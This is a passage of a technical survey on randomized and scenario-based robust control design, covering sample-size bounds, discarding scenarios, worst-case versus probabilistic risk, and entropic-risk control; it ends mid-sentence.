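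In practice, engineers used fewer samples than the theory required. *Application of Statistical Learning Control to the Design of a Fixed-Order Controller* (Ariola, Koltchinskii and Abdallah, 2012) reports that Vidyasagar calculated that one design problem needed more than 2 million samples and then used 200, acknowledging that the guarantee no longer held. The paper's algorithm recovers a guarantee by using the data to determine when the sample is large enough. For each candidate controller, it multiplies each plant's result by a random sign, +1 or −1, and averages the products. With enough plants, these averages are close to zero for every controller, so a large average for any one of them shows that the sample is still too small. The algorithm doubles the sample until the largest average falls below a threshold.

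They tried this on a flexible beam with uncertain gain, damping and frequency, using 3,688 random controllers and 50,753 random plants. The first batch of plants was enough. With 95% confidence, the chosen controller's average cost is within 0.1 of the best possible, excluding a set of at most 0.1% of the controllers. The best possible cost depends on the ranges from which the controllers were drawn, and widening those ranges lowered the cost from 0.600 to 0.576. A separate worst-case test, μ analysis, found a peak of 0.97 for the first controller, which confirmed that it was stable over the whole assumed range of uncertainty.

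### Replacing infinitely many constraints by N

In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) replaced the guarantee for every controller with one for only the controller that an optimizer returns. A designer chooses $d$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as gains, to minimize a linear cost $c^{\mathsf T}x$ subject to a requirement $f(x,q) \le 0$ for every value $q$ of the uncertain parameters. (To handle a nonlinear cost, the designer adds a variable $h$, minimizes $h$, and requires the cost to be at most $h$.) For each $q$, the acceptable designs must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

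Even under this assumption the problem has infinitely many constraints and is often intractable. Calafiore and Campi draw $N$ independent scenarios $q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(N)}$ and solve

$$\min_x\; c^{\mathsf T}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x, q^{(i)}) \le 0,\quad i = 1, \dots, N,$$

which is an ordinary convex program that standard software can handle.

For the cruise control, suppose an engineer wants the highest gain that keeps ninety randomly drawn cars stable. The lightest car sets the limit, $K = 2m - B$. If masses are uniform between 1000 and 3000 kg, the lightest of ninety cars typically weighs about 1022 kg. This gives a gain of 1994, compared with 1950 for the worst case. At a gain of 1994, about 1.1% of all cars are light enough to be unstable.

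The engineer could delete the other 89 cars from the problem and get the same gain. Calafiore and Campi call a constraint a support constraint if deleting it changes the solution, and a convex program in $d$ variables has at most $d$ of them. This bound follows from Helly's theorem. If a finite collection of convex sets in $d$ dimensions has no common point, then some $d+1$ of those sets have no common point. The relevant sets here are the $N$ constraint sets and the set of all designs strictly better than the optimum. They have no common point, because such a point would satisfy every constraint and be better than the optimum. So some $d+1$ of them have no common point, and the set of better designs must be one of these, because the constraint sets all contain the optimum. The other $d$ are constraint sets, and those $d$ constraints are enough to rule out any better design. Deleting any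 other constraint therefore leaves the solution the same, provided it is unique.

By Calafiore and Campi's theorem of 2005, a design based on $N$ scenarios has a violation probability of at most $d/(N+1)$ on average. If a design based on the first $N$ of $N+1$ random scenarios violates the last one, then the last one is a support constraint of the problem with all $N+1$. At most $d$ of the $N+1$ scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to come last, so the design violates the last one with probability at most $d/(N+1)$.

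### The bound of 2008

An average is not yet a statement with high confidence. Calafiore and Campi got one from Markov's inequality, which requires $N \ge d/(\varepsilon\delta) - 1$. With $d = 5$, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is just under 100 million scenarios. A later bound of theirs, from *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), is far better because δ enters only through its logarithm. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, then proved in 2008 that

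$$\Pr\{V(x_N^*) > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where $V(x_N^*)$ is the violation probability of the design $x_N^*$. No better bound holds for all convex problems, because this one is an equality whenever a problem is fully supported, that is, whenever it has exactly $d$ support constraints with probability 1.

The proof starts from such problems. Let α be the violation probability of a design made from only $d$ scenarios, and let $F$ be its distribution. Now add $N-d$ more scenarios. The original $d$ remain the support constraints exactly when the design satisfies all the new ones, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ groups of $d$ scenarios that could be the support constraints, all equally likely, and exactly one group is. Hence

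$$\binom{N}{d}\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{N-d}\,dF(\alpha) = 1 \quad\text{for every } N \ge d.$$

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is $F(\alpha) = \alpha^d$. Integrating from ε to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 gives the probability that the violation exceeds ε, and repeated integration by parts turns it into the sum above. For problems with fewer support constraints, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution to a ball that touches $d$ constraints, shift the constraints slightly at random to remove coincidences, and let the shifts shrink to zero. The probability that the violation exceeds ε is never higher for these problems than for fully supported ones.

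With $d = 1$, only the term $i = 0$ remains, and the bound becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$. This is the formula for the largest of $N$ sampled values, because finding the smallest level that no sampled cost exceeds is a convex program with one variable. For general $d$, the sum also determines the upper end of the binomial confidence interval for a probability of instability, with $x = d-1$ failures. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, choosing $d$ variables therefore requires as many samples as testing a fixed controller and seeing $d-1$ failures.

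To find $N$ one increases it until the sum falls below δ. For $d = 5$, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sum is 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ at $N = 458$ and 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ at $N = 459$, so 459 scenarios suffice. Two explicit formulas avoid the search. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, use

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right),$$

and Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive a version that replaces the 2 by $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ and $d$ by $d-1$.

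| Method, for $d = 5$, ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Average violation and Markov's inequality (2005) | 99,999,999 |
| Calafiore and Campi's later bound (2006) | 837 |
| Simple rule of Campi and colleagues | 753 |
| Explicit formula of Alamo and colleagues | 564 |
| Campi and Garatti's sum, solved for $N$ | 459 |

The number of scenarios needed depends on the number of design variables but, as with a fixed controller, not on the number of uncertain parameters. In the simple rule, each extra design variable adds $2/\varepsilon$ scenarios. By the average bound, a design from 459 scenarios has a violation probability of at most about 1.1% on average. Most of those scenarios are needed to reach the high confidence.

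### A compensator designed from 5,206 plants

Campi and colleagues work through a noise problem in which a plant obeys

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + c_1 w_t + c_2 w_{t-1}.$$

A measurable random disturbance $w$ drives the output $y$, and the designer wants to cancel it with the control $u_t = k_1 w_t + k_2 w_{t-1}$. If the four coefficients were known, $k_1 = -c_1/b$ and $k_2 = -c_2/b$ would cancel the disturbance completely, but they depend in a complicated way on two uncertain parameters, each uniform between −1/3 and 1/3. For any fixed plant, the variance of $y$ is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the problem is convex.

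The program has three variables, the two gains and the bound $h$ on the variance. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the simple rule gives 5,206 scenarios, while solving the sum directly would give about 2,900. The solution was $k_1 = -0.50$, $k_2 = -0.53$ and $h = 1.16$, so with near certainty the variance is at most 1.16 for all but 1% of plants.

The compensator designed for the nominal plant has gains of −0.2 and −0.5. It achieves zero variance on that plant, while the formulas give the robust compensator a variance of about 0.12. Campi and colleagues also simulate a plant near one corner of the uncertainty set, where the same formulas give the nominal compensator a variance of about 2.1 and the robust one about 0.1. In this example robustness adds little variance on the nominal plant, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

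### Discarding scenarios

The scenario design satisfies every sampled constraint, including those from a few unusual plants that a designer who tolerates a 5% failure rate could ignore. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* gives a guarantee for designs made after the designer removes some of the sampled constraints.

Suppose the designer removes $k$ scenarios, solves the problem again with the remaining $N-k$, and finds that the new design violates all $k$ removed ones. A design with violation probability $v$ fails on $k$ given fresh scenarios with probability $v^k$. Combining this with the distribution of $v$ from Campi and Garatti's theorem, and adding up over all $\binom{N}{k}$ choices of what to remove, gives

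$$\Pr\{V > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Because the calculation covers every possible choice, the designer may look at the data and remove the scenarios that worsen the objective most. The factor in front weakens the guarantee to account for this choice. With five variables, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a designer who draws 1,000 scenarios may remove ten.

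For the cruise control's single gain, the factor is 1, and the designer may remove the 20 lightest of 1,000 sampled cars, which raises the gain from about 1954 to about 2034. If the designer knew the distribution of masses exactly and allowed 5% of cars to be unstable, the best gain would be 2150. With 100,000 sampled cars, the designer could safely discard about 4,700 and reach a gain of about 2140. Discarding scenarios therefore brings the design close to the chance-constrained optimum, but only with many more scenarios than the basic method needs.

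### Counting the support constraints afterwards

The 2008 bound must allow for a solution that depends on $d$ scenarios, one for each variable. A controller with 100 variables therefore needs well over 2,000 scenarios at ε = 0.05, since with 2,000 the sum is still about one half, yet the solution may depend on only five of them. In 2018 Campi and Garatti published bounds that use the number observed in the solution, under the name wait-and-judge optimization, and with Federico Ramponi they extended the idea to nonconvex decisions.

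A short counting argument shows why this works. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ scenarios, taken alone, would have led the same procedure to the same design. The other $N-k$ scenarios then act as tests that the design has passed. If its violation probability exceeded $\varepsilon_k$, it would pass them all with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon_k)^{N-k}$. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible groups of size $k$, and $k$ could be anything from 0 to $N-1$. Giving each value of $k$ an equal share of δ leads to

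$$\varepsilon_k = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{N\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{1/(N-k)}.$$

For $N = 1000$, $k = 5$ and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 4.9%, whatever the number of variables. The designer learns ε only after solving the problem, and the guarantee is weak if the solution depends on many scenarios. The argument does not use convexity, so the bound is looser than necessary for convex programs. With 459 scenarios and five support constraints, it gives 9.6%, whereas the 2008 bound gives 5% for a problem with five variables.

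### Testing the design on fresh samples

Another option is to separate design from testing. Calafiore and Campi point out that once the design exists, an engineer can draw a new batch of scenarios and estimate the design's violation probability by counting violations. The new samples did not influence the design, so the formulas for a fixed controller apply again. This helps when solving a large optimization problem takes a lot of computation and running a simulation takes little.

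*On Repetitive Scenario Design* turns this into a loop. The designer solves a scenario program with few samples, tests the result on fresh samples, and starts again if it fails. With five variables and 100 scenarios, a fully supported problem yields a design with a violation probability below 5% about 56% of the time. If the test were perfect, the designer would need 1.8 attempts on average, each with 100 design scenarios instead of 459. Each optimization problem is smaller, but the designer may have to solve several, and real tests are imperfect and need samples of their own.

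Testing one design after another raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Each new design must therefore pass slightly more tests than the last, to keep the total probability of error within δ. If attempt $j$ is allowed an error probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 j^2)$, the total is at most δ over any number of attempts. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first design must pass 280 fresh tests and the tenth must pass 369.

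Alamo and colleagues object to the usual rule of rejecting a design after a single failure. A design that fails for 1% of plants is well within a 5% allowance, but it has just a 6% chance of passing 280 tests without a failure. Their scheme, sequential probabilistic validation, permits some failures and compensates with more tests. By their formula, 825 tests with up to ten failures allowed give the same protection as 280 tests with none allowed, and a design that fails for 1% of plants passes about 79% of the time.

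### What convexity and independence are for

Convexity makes the program solvable and limits the number of support constraints. Without convexity, even a program with one variable can have as many support constraints as scenarios. Suppose a machine must run at the lowest speed that avoids vibration, and each scenario forbids one band of speeds. If the bands lie edge to edge, removing any one of them allows a lower speed, so every scenario is a support constraint.

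This is a serious restriction in control, where stability is usually not a convex function of the feedback gains. Engineers can sometimes avoid it by choosing different variables. In another example, Campi and colleagues designed a controller $C = Q/(1+GQ)$ for a known stable plant $G$ by optimizing over $Q$ instead of $C$. This makes the problem convex because the plant's input and output depend linearly on the unknowns in $Q$. The researchers drew 1,042 random disturbances and minimized the worst output energy among them, subject to a limit on the control input. With limits of 2, 0.8 and 0.2, the bound on the energy was 0.75, 3.61 and 90.94, so engineers can also use the method to measure how much performance they lose with a weaker actuator.

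Some nonconvex problems split into $M$ convex ones, for example when the design includes on/off choices. The designer can then apply the convex bound to each with confidence parameter $\delta/M$. Ten on/off choices give $M = 1024$, which raises the number of scenarios required by the simple rule from 753 to 1,030. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) extends the theory to a class of nonconvex programs, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) addresses controller design specifically. The counting argument above requires no structure, but it helps only if few scenarios affect the solution. Uniform convergence remains the broadest guarantee for a family with finite VC dimension. It covers every controller in the family, including one from an optimizer that stopped early, whereas the 2008 theorem covers only the exact optimum.

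The scenarios must be independent because the proofs multiply probabilities, as in $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$. If an engineer makes 459 test drives with the same car, the gusts are sampled 459 times but the mass only once, and the theorem gives no guarantee for other cars. Values within a scenario may depend on one another. Each of the 1,042 disturbances in the last example is a signal of 300 time steps whose values are strongly related, and the whole signal counts as one draw. The bounds for nonconvex problems that rest on the counting argument do not require convexity, but they still require independent scenarios.

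## The argument for accepting a small risk, 1996 to 2011

A scenario design leaves some cases uncovered on purpose, such as the lightest 1% or so of cars in the cruise control example. Researchers have given three reasons for accepting this risk. A worst-case guarantee can take too long to compute, reduce performance too much, or carry an unstated risk of its own.

### Computing time and lost performance

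The first reason to accept a small risk comes from the hardness results of the 1990s, which leave designers with a choice between slow exact answers and quick but cautious bounds. In *A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for Control Synthesis and Performance Verification*, Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo call this the fundamental trade-off of the worst-case method and present random sampling as a way out. But sampling is fast because it solves an easier problem, so this reason only matters if solving that problem is good enough.

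Work on conservatism suggests that the set of failing cases is often small. In *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) compare the failing cases to icicles because they reach far toward the nominal plant but take up little volume. In one example, a polynomial has 12 uncertain coefficients, and Kharitonov's theorem guarantees stability while every coefficient stays within 0.021 of its nominal value. Lagoa and Barmish increased this bound by about 40%, to 0.03, drew 100,000 polynomials uniformly, and estimated that 99.95% were stable.

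In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu give a more extreme example, a polynomial with four parameters. It reaches the border of instability when the first parameter equals 0.01, so no worst-case analysis can certify a larger radius. They drew 4,603 samples from a box of radius 0.5 and found all of them stable. With 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of that box is unstable. The paper reports that the box has 6.25 million times the volume of the box of radius 0.01, but the ratio is this large only because the box is 50 times wider in each of four dimensions.

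Campi and Garatti explain in *Variable Robustness Control* why shrinking the whole uncertainty set and keeping the worst-case method is usually a poor way to gain performance. With ten parameters, cutting every range to 70% of its width leaves $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of the volume. If a thin, protruding part of the set is what limits performance, excluding only that part removes far less volume, and discarding scenarios is a way to search for such regions. They treat ε as adjustable and plot the achievable performance against the violation probability, so that the user can choose a point on the curve.

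They also limit where the argument applies. Robust control began with the problem of stability, and they write that designers can hardly accept risk there in exchange for performance. Campi and Garatti (2007), in *Modulating robustness in robust control*, likewise concede that standard robust control is the right method when a requirement must hold in every case.

### Cases outside the uncertainty set

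Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that even a worst-case design carries some risk, because its guarantee holds only within the assumed uncertainty set. For example, the cruise control with a gain of 1950 is stable for every car between 1000 and 3000 kg but unstable for a 900 kg car. They prove that, for a broad class of linear plants and controllers, there is always a value of a plant coefficient outside the assumed range that makes the loop unstable.

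Sometimes no bounded set can contain every real case. Chen and colleagues describe a tank that drains through an outlet at a rate proportional to the square root of the liquid's height. A linear model of small changes around a height $\bar H$ contains the coefficient $\rho/(2A\sqrt{\bar H})$, where $A$ is the tank's cross-section and $\rho$ describes the outlet. This coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties. In the textbook section *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle likewise gives choosing a set large enough to cover all possibilities as the first difficulty of worst-case analysis.

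To compare the two kinds of design, let $M$ be the real cases inside the assumed set and $E$ the real cases outside it. Chen and colleagues write the failure probability of a worst-case design as

$$P_w = \Pr\{\text{failure} \mid E\}\,\Pr\{E\},$$

since it never fails inside the set. A probabilistic design can fail in both places:

$$P_p = \Pr\{\text{failure} \mid M\}\,\Pr\{M\} + \Pr\{\text{failure} \mid E\}\,\Pr\{E\}.$$

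The conditional probabilities given $E$ are for different controllers and may differ widely. Suppose that 2% of real cases lie outside the set and that the worst-case design fails in half of them, so its risk is 1%. A probabilistic design that fails in 0.1% of cases both inside and outside the set has a tenth of that risk. If it instead fails in 0.1% of cases inside the set and half of those outside, its risk is about 1.1%, slightly more than the worst-case design's.

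The comparison therefore depends on behaviour outside the set, where neither method gives a guarantee. Chen and colleagues expect probabilistic designs to do better there. They reason that a worst-case designer works only on behaviour inside the set, and they report that the performance of probabilistic designs tends to degrade slowly. Both tendencies are plausible, but neither follows from the decomposition.

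### Two controllers for one plant

Their numerical example is a plant whose output $y$ obeys $dy/dt = py + qu$, which engineers write as $q/(s-p)$. The plant is unstable without control when $p$ is positive, and $q$ is the strength of the control input $u$. Controller A is $30/(s+10)$, which responds to the output with a short lag. Controller B multiplies the output by 2. Both controllers oppose deviations in the output.

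With controller B, the loop obeys $dy/dt = (p-2q)\,y$, so it is stable when $p < 2q$. With controller A, stability depends on the roots of

$$s^2 + (10-p)\,s + (30q - 10p),$$

and both coefficients must be positive, which means $p < 10$ and $p < 3q$.

The parameters $p$ and $q$ are independent and normally distributed, $p$ with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and $q$ with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The designer assumes that each parameter lies within 17 of its mean, so $p$ runs from −27 to 7 and $q$ from 3 to 37. Controller A is stable throughout this box. Controller B fails in one corner, where $q$ is below 3.5 and $p$ is above 6, so Chen and colleagues treat B as the probabilistic design.

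Controller A fails whenever $p$ is 10 or more, which is two standard deviations above the mean and has probability 0.0228. Violations of its other condition add almost nothing to this probability. Controller B fails when $2q - p$ is zero or less. This quantity has mean 50 and standard deviation $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$, so zero is 3.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of failure is 0.0002. Controller A, the worst-case design, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as controller B.

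The paper reports the totals. The same distributions also give the split between failures inside and outside the box.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest box radius with guaranteed stability | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Unstable share of the box of radius 17 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Probability of failure inside the box | 0 | 0.0000007 |
| Probability of failure outside the box | 0.0228 | 0.0002 |

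About 9% of plants lie outside the box. Controller A fails for a quarter of them and controller B for about one in 440. Controller A covers a corner of the box where plants almost never fall, but it fails just beyond an edge that plants cross fairly often.

The shape of the box causes most of this. A radius of 17 is 1.7 standard deviations of $p$ but 3.4 standard deviations of $q$, so the box is short in the direction where plants vary most. Chen and colleagues don't try another shape. If the box instead extends $t$ standard deviations in each direction, controller A is stable throughout it for $t$ up to 2.0. For controller B the limit satisfies $-10 + 10t = 2(20 - 5t)$, which gives $t = 2.5$, so a worst-case designer using this box would also choose controller B. In Chen and colleagues' second example, where the worst-case design is 22,000 times as likely to fail, the corresponding limits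 on $t$ are 2.5 and 4.25, and the worst-case designer would again switch controllers.

The danger in this example comes from the badly shaped uncertainty set, so the example doesn't show that insisting on every case in a set is dangerous. A designer who doesn't know the standard deviations can't reshape the box, but can't calculate the probabilities of 0.0228 and 0.0002 either.

### Plotting robustness against the size of the error

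Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo proposed describing a controller's robustness with a curve instead of a single number, the margin. Let $P(\rho)$ be the fraction of the box of radius $\rho$ in which the requirement holds. Their curve, the confidence degradation function, gives for each radius $r$ the smallest value of $P(\rho)$ over all radii $\rho$ up to $r$.

Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2006), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis — Risks, Complexity and Algorithms*, draw this curve for the second example, with controllers $4000/(s+40)$ and 10. The deterministic margins are 49.6 and 46.4, which favour the first controller, but the curves cross just beyond these radii. At a radius of 60, the first controller is stable in 84% of the box and the second in 92.5%. The first controller fails whenever $p$ exceeds 40, so its curve falls steeply once the box reaches $p = 40$.

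Taking the smallest value over all smaller boxes matters because $P(\rho)$ can rise as $\rho$ grows. Suppose that a machine vibrates only when one parameter is between 1 and 1.1 units away from its nominal value, in either direction. The requirement holds for 91% of values in the interval of radius 1.1 and for 95% in the interval of radius 2, because the wider interval adds only good values.

Estimating the curve separately at many radii would take many simulations. The researchers avoid most of them by starting with the largest box and reusing its samples. A uniform sample from the largest box that lands in a smaller one is also a uniform sample from the smaller one. When the radius shrinks by a small fraction $h$, roughly a fraction $dh$ of the samples falls outside the new box, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and only those need replacing. If the largest radius is λ times the smallest,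 the average total number of simulations is therefore less than $1 + d\ln\lambda$ times the number needed for a single radius, however fine the grid. For 20 parameters and a tenfold range, the multiplier $1 + d\ln\lambda$ is about 47.

### When nobody knows the distribution

The usual objection to probabilistic robustness is that engineers rarely know how the parameters are distributed, and the choice of distribution can matter a great deal. Lagoa and Barmish consider a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its average response to a slowly varying force is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniformly distributed and 2.00 if it is concentrated near the middle of the range. Bai and colleagues point out that an analyst who is free to choose any distribution can make the probability of failure 0 by placing all the weight on good cases, or 1 by placing it all on bad ones.

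Barmish and Lagoa answered the objection in 1997 with a guarantee that holds for a class of distributions. They assume that the parameters are independent and bounded, that positive and negative deviations from the nominal value are equally likely, and that larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. The designer doesn't need to know anything else about the distribution. Their example is a factory that aims for a nominal value and usually produces parts close to it.

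Any such distribution of one parameter is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centred at the nominal value. The probability of success is then an average of the probabilities for those intervals, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The designer therefore only needs to check uniform distributions, including those on intervals narrower than the assumed range. With several parameters, each may have its own interval width. Lagoa and Barmish call this the truncation principle. The confidence degradation curve gives the corresponding bound when all directions are equally likely and a single radius describes the size of the error.

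If the set of good cases is convex and symmetric about the nominal plant, there is no need to search for the worst widths. The slices of such a set are largest at the centre, so widening an interval cannot raise the fraction of good cases. The uniform distribution over the full range is therefore the worst in the class, a result called the uniformity principle. An engineer who samples from this distribution gets a lower bound on the probability of a good case under every other distribution in the class.

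Many requirements don't have good sets of this form. Lagoa and Barmish describe a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output voltage must stay below 96.3 volts. Sampling the capacitances uniformly gives a 69% chance of meeting the limit over their full ranges, but 49% over much narrower ranges. A factory that made capacitors more precisely would produce more faulty circuits, because many of the bad values lie close to the nominal ones. An engineer who sampled only from the full ranges would overestimate the chance of meeting the limit.

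For some problems, a cautious bound is still easy to get. For the earlier polynomial with 12 coefficients, Lagoa and Barmish count a sample as good only if Kharitonov's theorem shows that every polynomial in the box between that sample and the nominal polynomial is stable. Of 100,000 samples, 99.94% pass. This figure estimates a lower bound on the probability of stability for every distribution in the class, and it is only slightly below the ordinary estimate of 99.95%. Because Kharitonov's theorem is a worst-case test, the example shows that engineers can combine worst-case and probabilistic methods.

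The assumptions about the class exclude some realistic cases. For the cruise control at a gain of 2950, the theory gives a highest violation probability of 25% over all distributions that are symmetric about 2000 kg and whose density never increases with distance from it. This result does not cover the earlier fleet in which at least half the cars are unstable, because that fleet has too many light cars to be symmetric. Independence can also fail, for example when a hot day changes every component in the same direction.

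Bai and colleagues justify the uniform distribution differently. Their first theorem concerns measuring the volume of the bad set without knowing where it lies. Uniform sampling gives the right volume wherever the set is, whereas any other distribution gives too much or too little weight to some locations. They call this result "not surprising". Their second theorem concerns finding the maximum of a function that changes at a limited rate. Among the densities they consider, the uniform one needs the fewest samples to guarantee a result close to the maximum for all such functions, because any other density samples some region thinly and the maximum could be there. These theorems support using the uniform distribution to explore a set, but unlike the Barmish–Lagoa result, they don't relate the volume of the bad set to how often failures will occur in use.

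### Opponents and coin flips

A probabilistic guarantee also assumes that no opponent chooses the system's parameters. LaValle's *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* describes this as assuming that nature will keep choosing as it did in past trials. If an opponent can choose the load of a car, a 1% probability of violation offers no protection, because the opponent will choose a load from that 1% every time. A designer can instead require the system to work for every value of the parameters that the opponent controls, and sample only the rest.

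Randomness helps against an opponent who has to move first. The forum post *Can noise have power?* quotes an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which either a third or two thirds of a long list of bits are ones, and the task is to find out which. For a list of 3 million bits, any fixed reading order may need 2,000,001 bits, because an opponent who knows the order can arrange the first 2 million to contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. If the bits are picked at random, the opponent can't predict which ones will be read. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority among 250 random bits is wrong less than once in a million times, however long the list is.

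Marco Campi applied this way of thinking to control in *Why is resorting to fate wise?* (*European Journal of Control*, 2010). In his lecture slides, *Randomization in Systems and Control*, he calls an algorithm successful with probability $p$ if it gives a correct answer with at least that probability in every situation. The probability comes from the algorithm's own random choices, so the user doesn't need to know how often each situation occurs, and a wrong model of nature can't invalidate the guarantee.

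His example is the estimation of an unknown number θ from measurements $y_t = \theta u_t + n_t$, where the engineer chooses the inputs $u_t$ and knows nothing about the disturbances $n_t$. With inputs fixed in advance, the disturbances could imitate any value of θ, so no deterministic method can guarantee an interval. Now suppose that the engineer chooses each input as +1 or −1 by flipping a fair coin, and that the disturbances don't respond to the flips. Then

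$$u_t y_t = \theta + u_t n_t,$$

which is equally likely to be above or below θ whenever $n_t$ is not zero. Ten such products all land on the same side with probability at most 2/1024. The interval from the smallest to the largest therefore contains θ with probability at least 99.8%, whatever the disturbances are. Campi and Erik Weyer refined the idea by using averages of the products, so that the interval narrows as measurements accumulate.

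Campi presents the scenario approach as another success of randomization, but the argument applies only to the confidence 1 − δ, which comes from the random draw of scenarios, as in the coin example. The violation probability ε still depends on the distribution of the scenarios. If the engineer chose that distribution for convenience, ε is a share of the uncertainty set, and converting it to a failure rate requires data about real plants or assumptions like those of Barmish and Lagoa.

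In *Probability in Control?*, Willems replied to Campi that he accepted randomized algorithms in cryptography and for computing integrals. But he saw little use for them when a designer wants robust stability, which by definition means stability for all parameter values. He also struggled to think of a convincing case in which a designer knows exactly how often each plant occurs but can't measure the plant at hand. A manufacturer that ships one cruise control for a whole fleet comes close, since it may have good statistics on loads but can't weigh each car before each trip. However, the controller could estimate the car's mass while driving, which weakens the case for a single fixed gain.

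Willems offers engineers a modest justification for using probabilities. They can read a guarantee as a certificate that a device works well under benchmark conditions, which may differ from the conditions of use. His examples include robust stability near a nominal plant, so on this reading worst-case guarantees also certify performance under a benchmark. The designer then has to ask which benchmark better predicts how the device will behave in use.

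### Severe failures within the permitted fraction

A small ε does not rule out a disaster, because the true maximum cost may be far above the largest sampled cost. Bai and colleagues warn that the number of samples needed to get close to the maximum grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose each parameter ranges over an interval of length 1 and a sample must come within 0.05 of the worst case in every parameter. With two parameters, the region that is close enough has 1% of the volume, and 459 samples will hit it with 99% probability. With ten parameters, the same probability requires about 46 billion samples.

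Designers can respond in several ways. They can demand stability for the entire set and accept a risk only for performance, in line with Campi and Garatti's concession. They can set a much smaller ε for dangerous failures than for harmless ones, which requires more scenarios. They can also include severity in the objective, for example with the exponential cost that underlies entropic risk, which Campi and Garatti mention as a more cautious form of the average approach.

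## Exponential costs in control, 1972 to 2000

Engineers could include severity in the objective before robust control took shape. In Howard and Matheson (1972), *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, the decision maker maximises the certain equivalent of an MDP's reward, which is the sure reward they value as much as the uncertain one. For costs, the certain equivalent is the largest sure cost they would accept in place of the uncertain one.

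Howard and Matheson assume constant risk sensitivity, so raising every possible cost by 10 also raises the certain equivalent by 10. Only the plain mean and an exponential weighting of costs have this property. With exponential weighting, the certain equivalent of a cost $Z$ is the entropic risk $\rho_\theta(Z) = (1/\theta)\log E[e^{\theta Z}]$.

The exponential also makes the problem easy to solve step by step. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, costs already paid multiply the whole expectation by a constant and have no effect on which action is best next. If $J_t(x)$ is the lowest entropic risk from state $x$ at time $t$ onward, then

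$$J_t(x) = \min_u \Big\{ c(x,u) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log \sum_y p(y \mid x,u)\, e^{\theta J_{t+1}(y)} \Big\},$$

and a computer can work backwards from the last step. Howard and Matheson use such a recursion for processes of limited duration and a second procedure, policy iteration, for processes that run forever.

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance each week of a breakdown that costs 100, unless its owner pays 2 for a service. Breakdowns cost 1 a week on average, so an owner who minimises the mean cost never pays for the service. At θ = 0.05, the entropic risk of a week without service is 18.1, so an owner who minimises entropic risk always pays. This owner starts paying at θ ≈ 0.013.

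The owner's choice is the same every week, whatever past breakdowns have cost. This is convenient but not always sensible, since an owner with 150 in the bank can survive one breakdown but not two, and so has reason to be more careful after the first. With most other risk measures, the best action depends on accumulated costs, so the algorithm has to track them. Wang and Chapman report that minimising entropic risk for a simulated stormwater system took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores, while minimising CVaR took 136 hours, though they had not written their code for speed.

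Discounting fits less well with exponential costs. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* call the discounted problem tricky because the answer depends on how one interprets the discount. If γ multiplies the costs, a cost $t$ steps ahead enters the exponent with weight θγᵗ instead of θ. Risk aversion therefore fades with time, and the best policy changes over time even for a time-invariant system.

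### Noise as an opponent

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied the exponential to the quadratic costs of LQG control. The optimal controller is still linear, but its gains depend on the covariance of the noise. In ordinary LQG control, the optimal gains are the same as for a plant without noise, a property called certainty equivalence.

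A single step of the cruise control shows the difference. Let $x$ be the gap between the actual and the desired speed, $u$ the controller's correction, and $w$ a gust with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is half of $u^2 + (x+u+w)^2$. If θσ² is below 1, its entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[u^2 + \frac{(x+u)^2}{1-\theta\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{2\theta}\log(1-\theta\sigma^2).$$

When θ is close to zero, the best correction is $u = -x/2$, however strong the gusts are. When θσ² = 0.5, the remaining deviation counts double, so the best correction is $u = -2x/3$.

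Jacobson showed that the same controllers solve games without any randomness. In this example, an opponent picks the gust to make the cost as large as possible but has to pay $w^2/(2\theta\sigma^2)$ for it:

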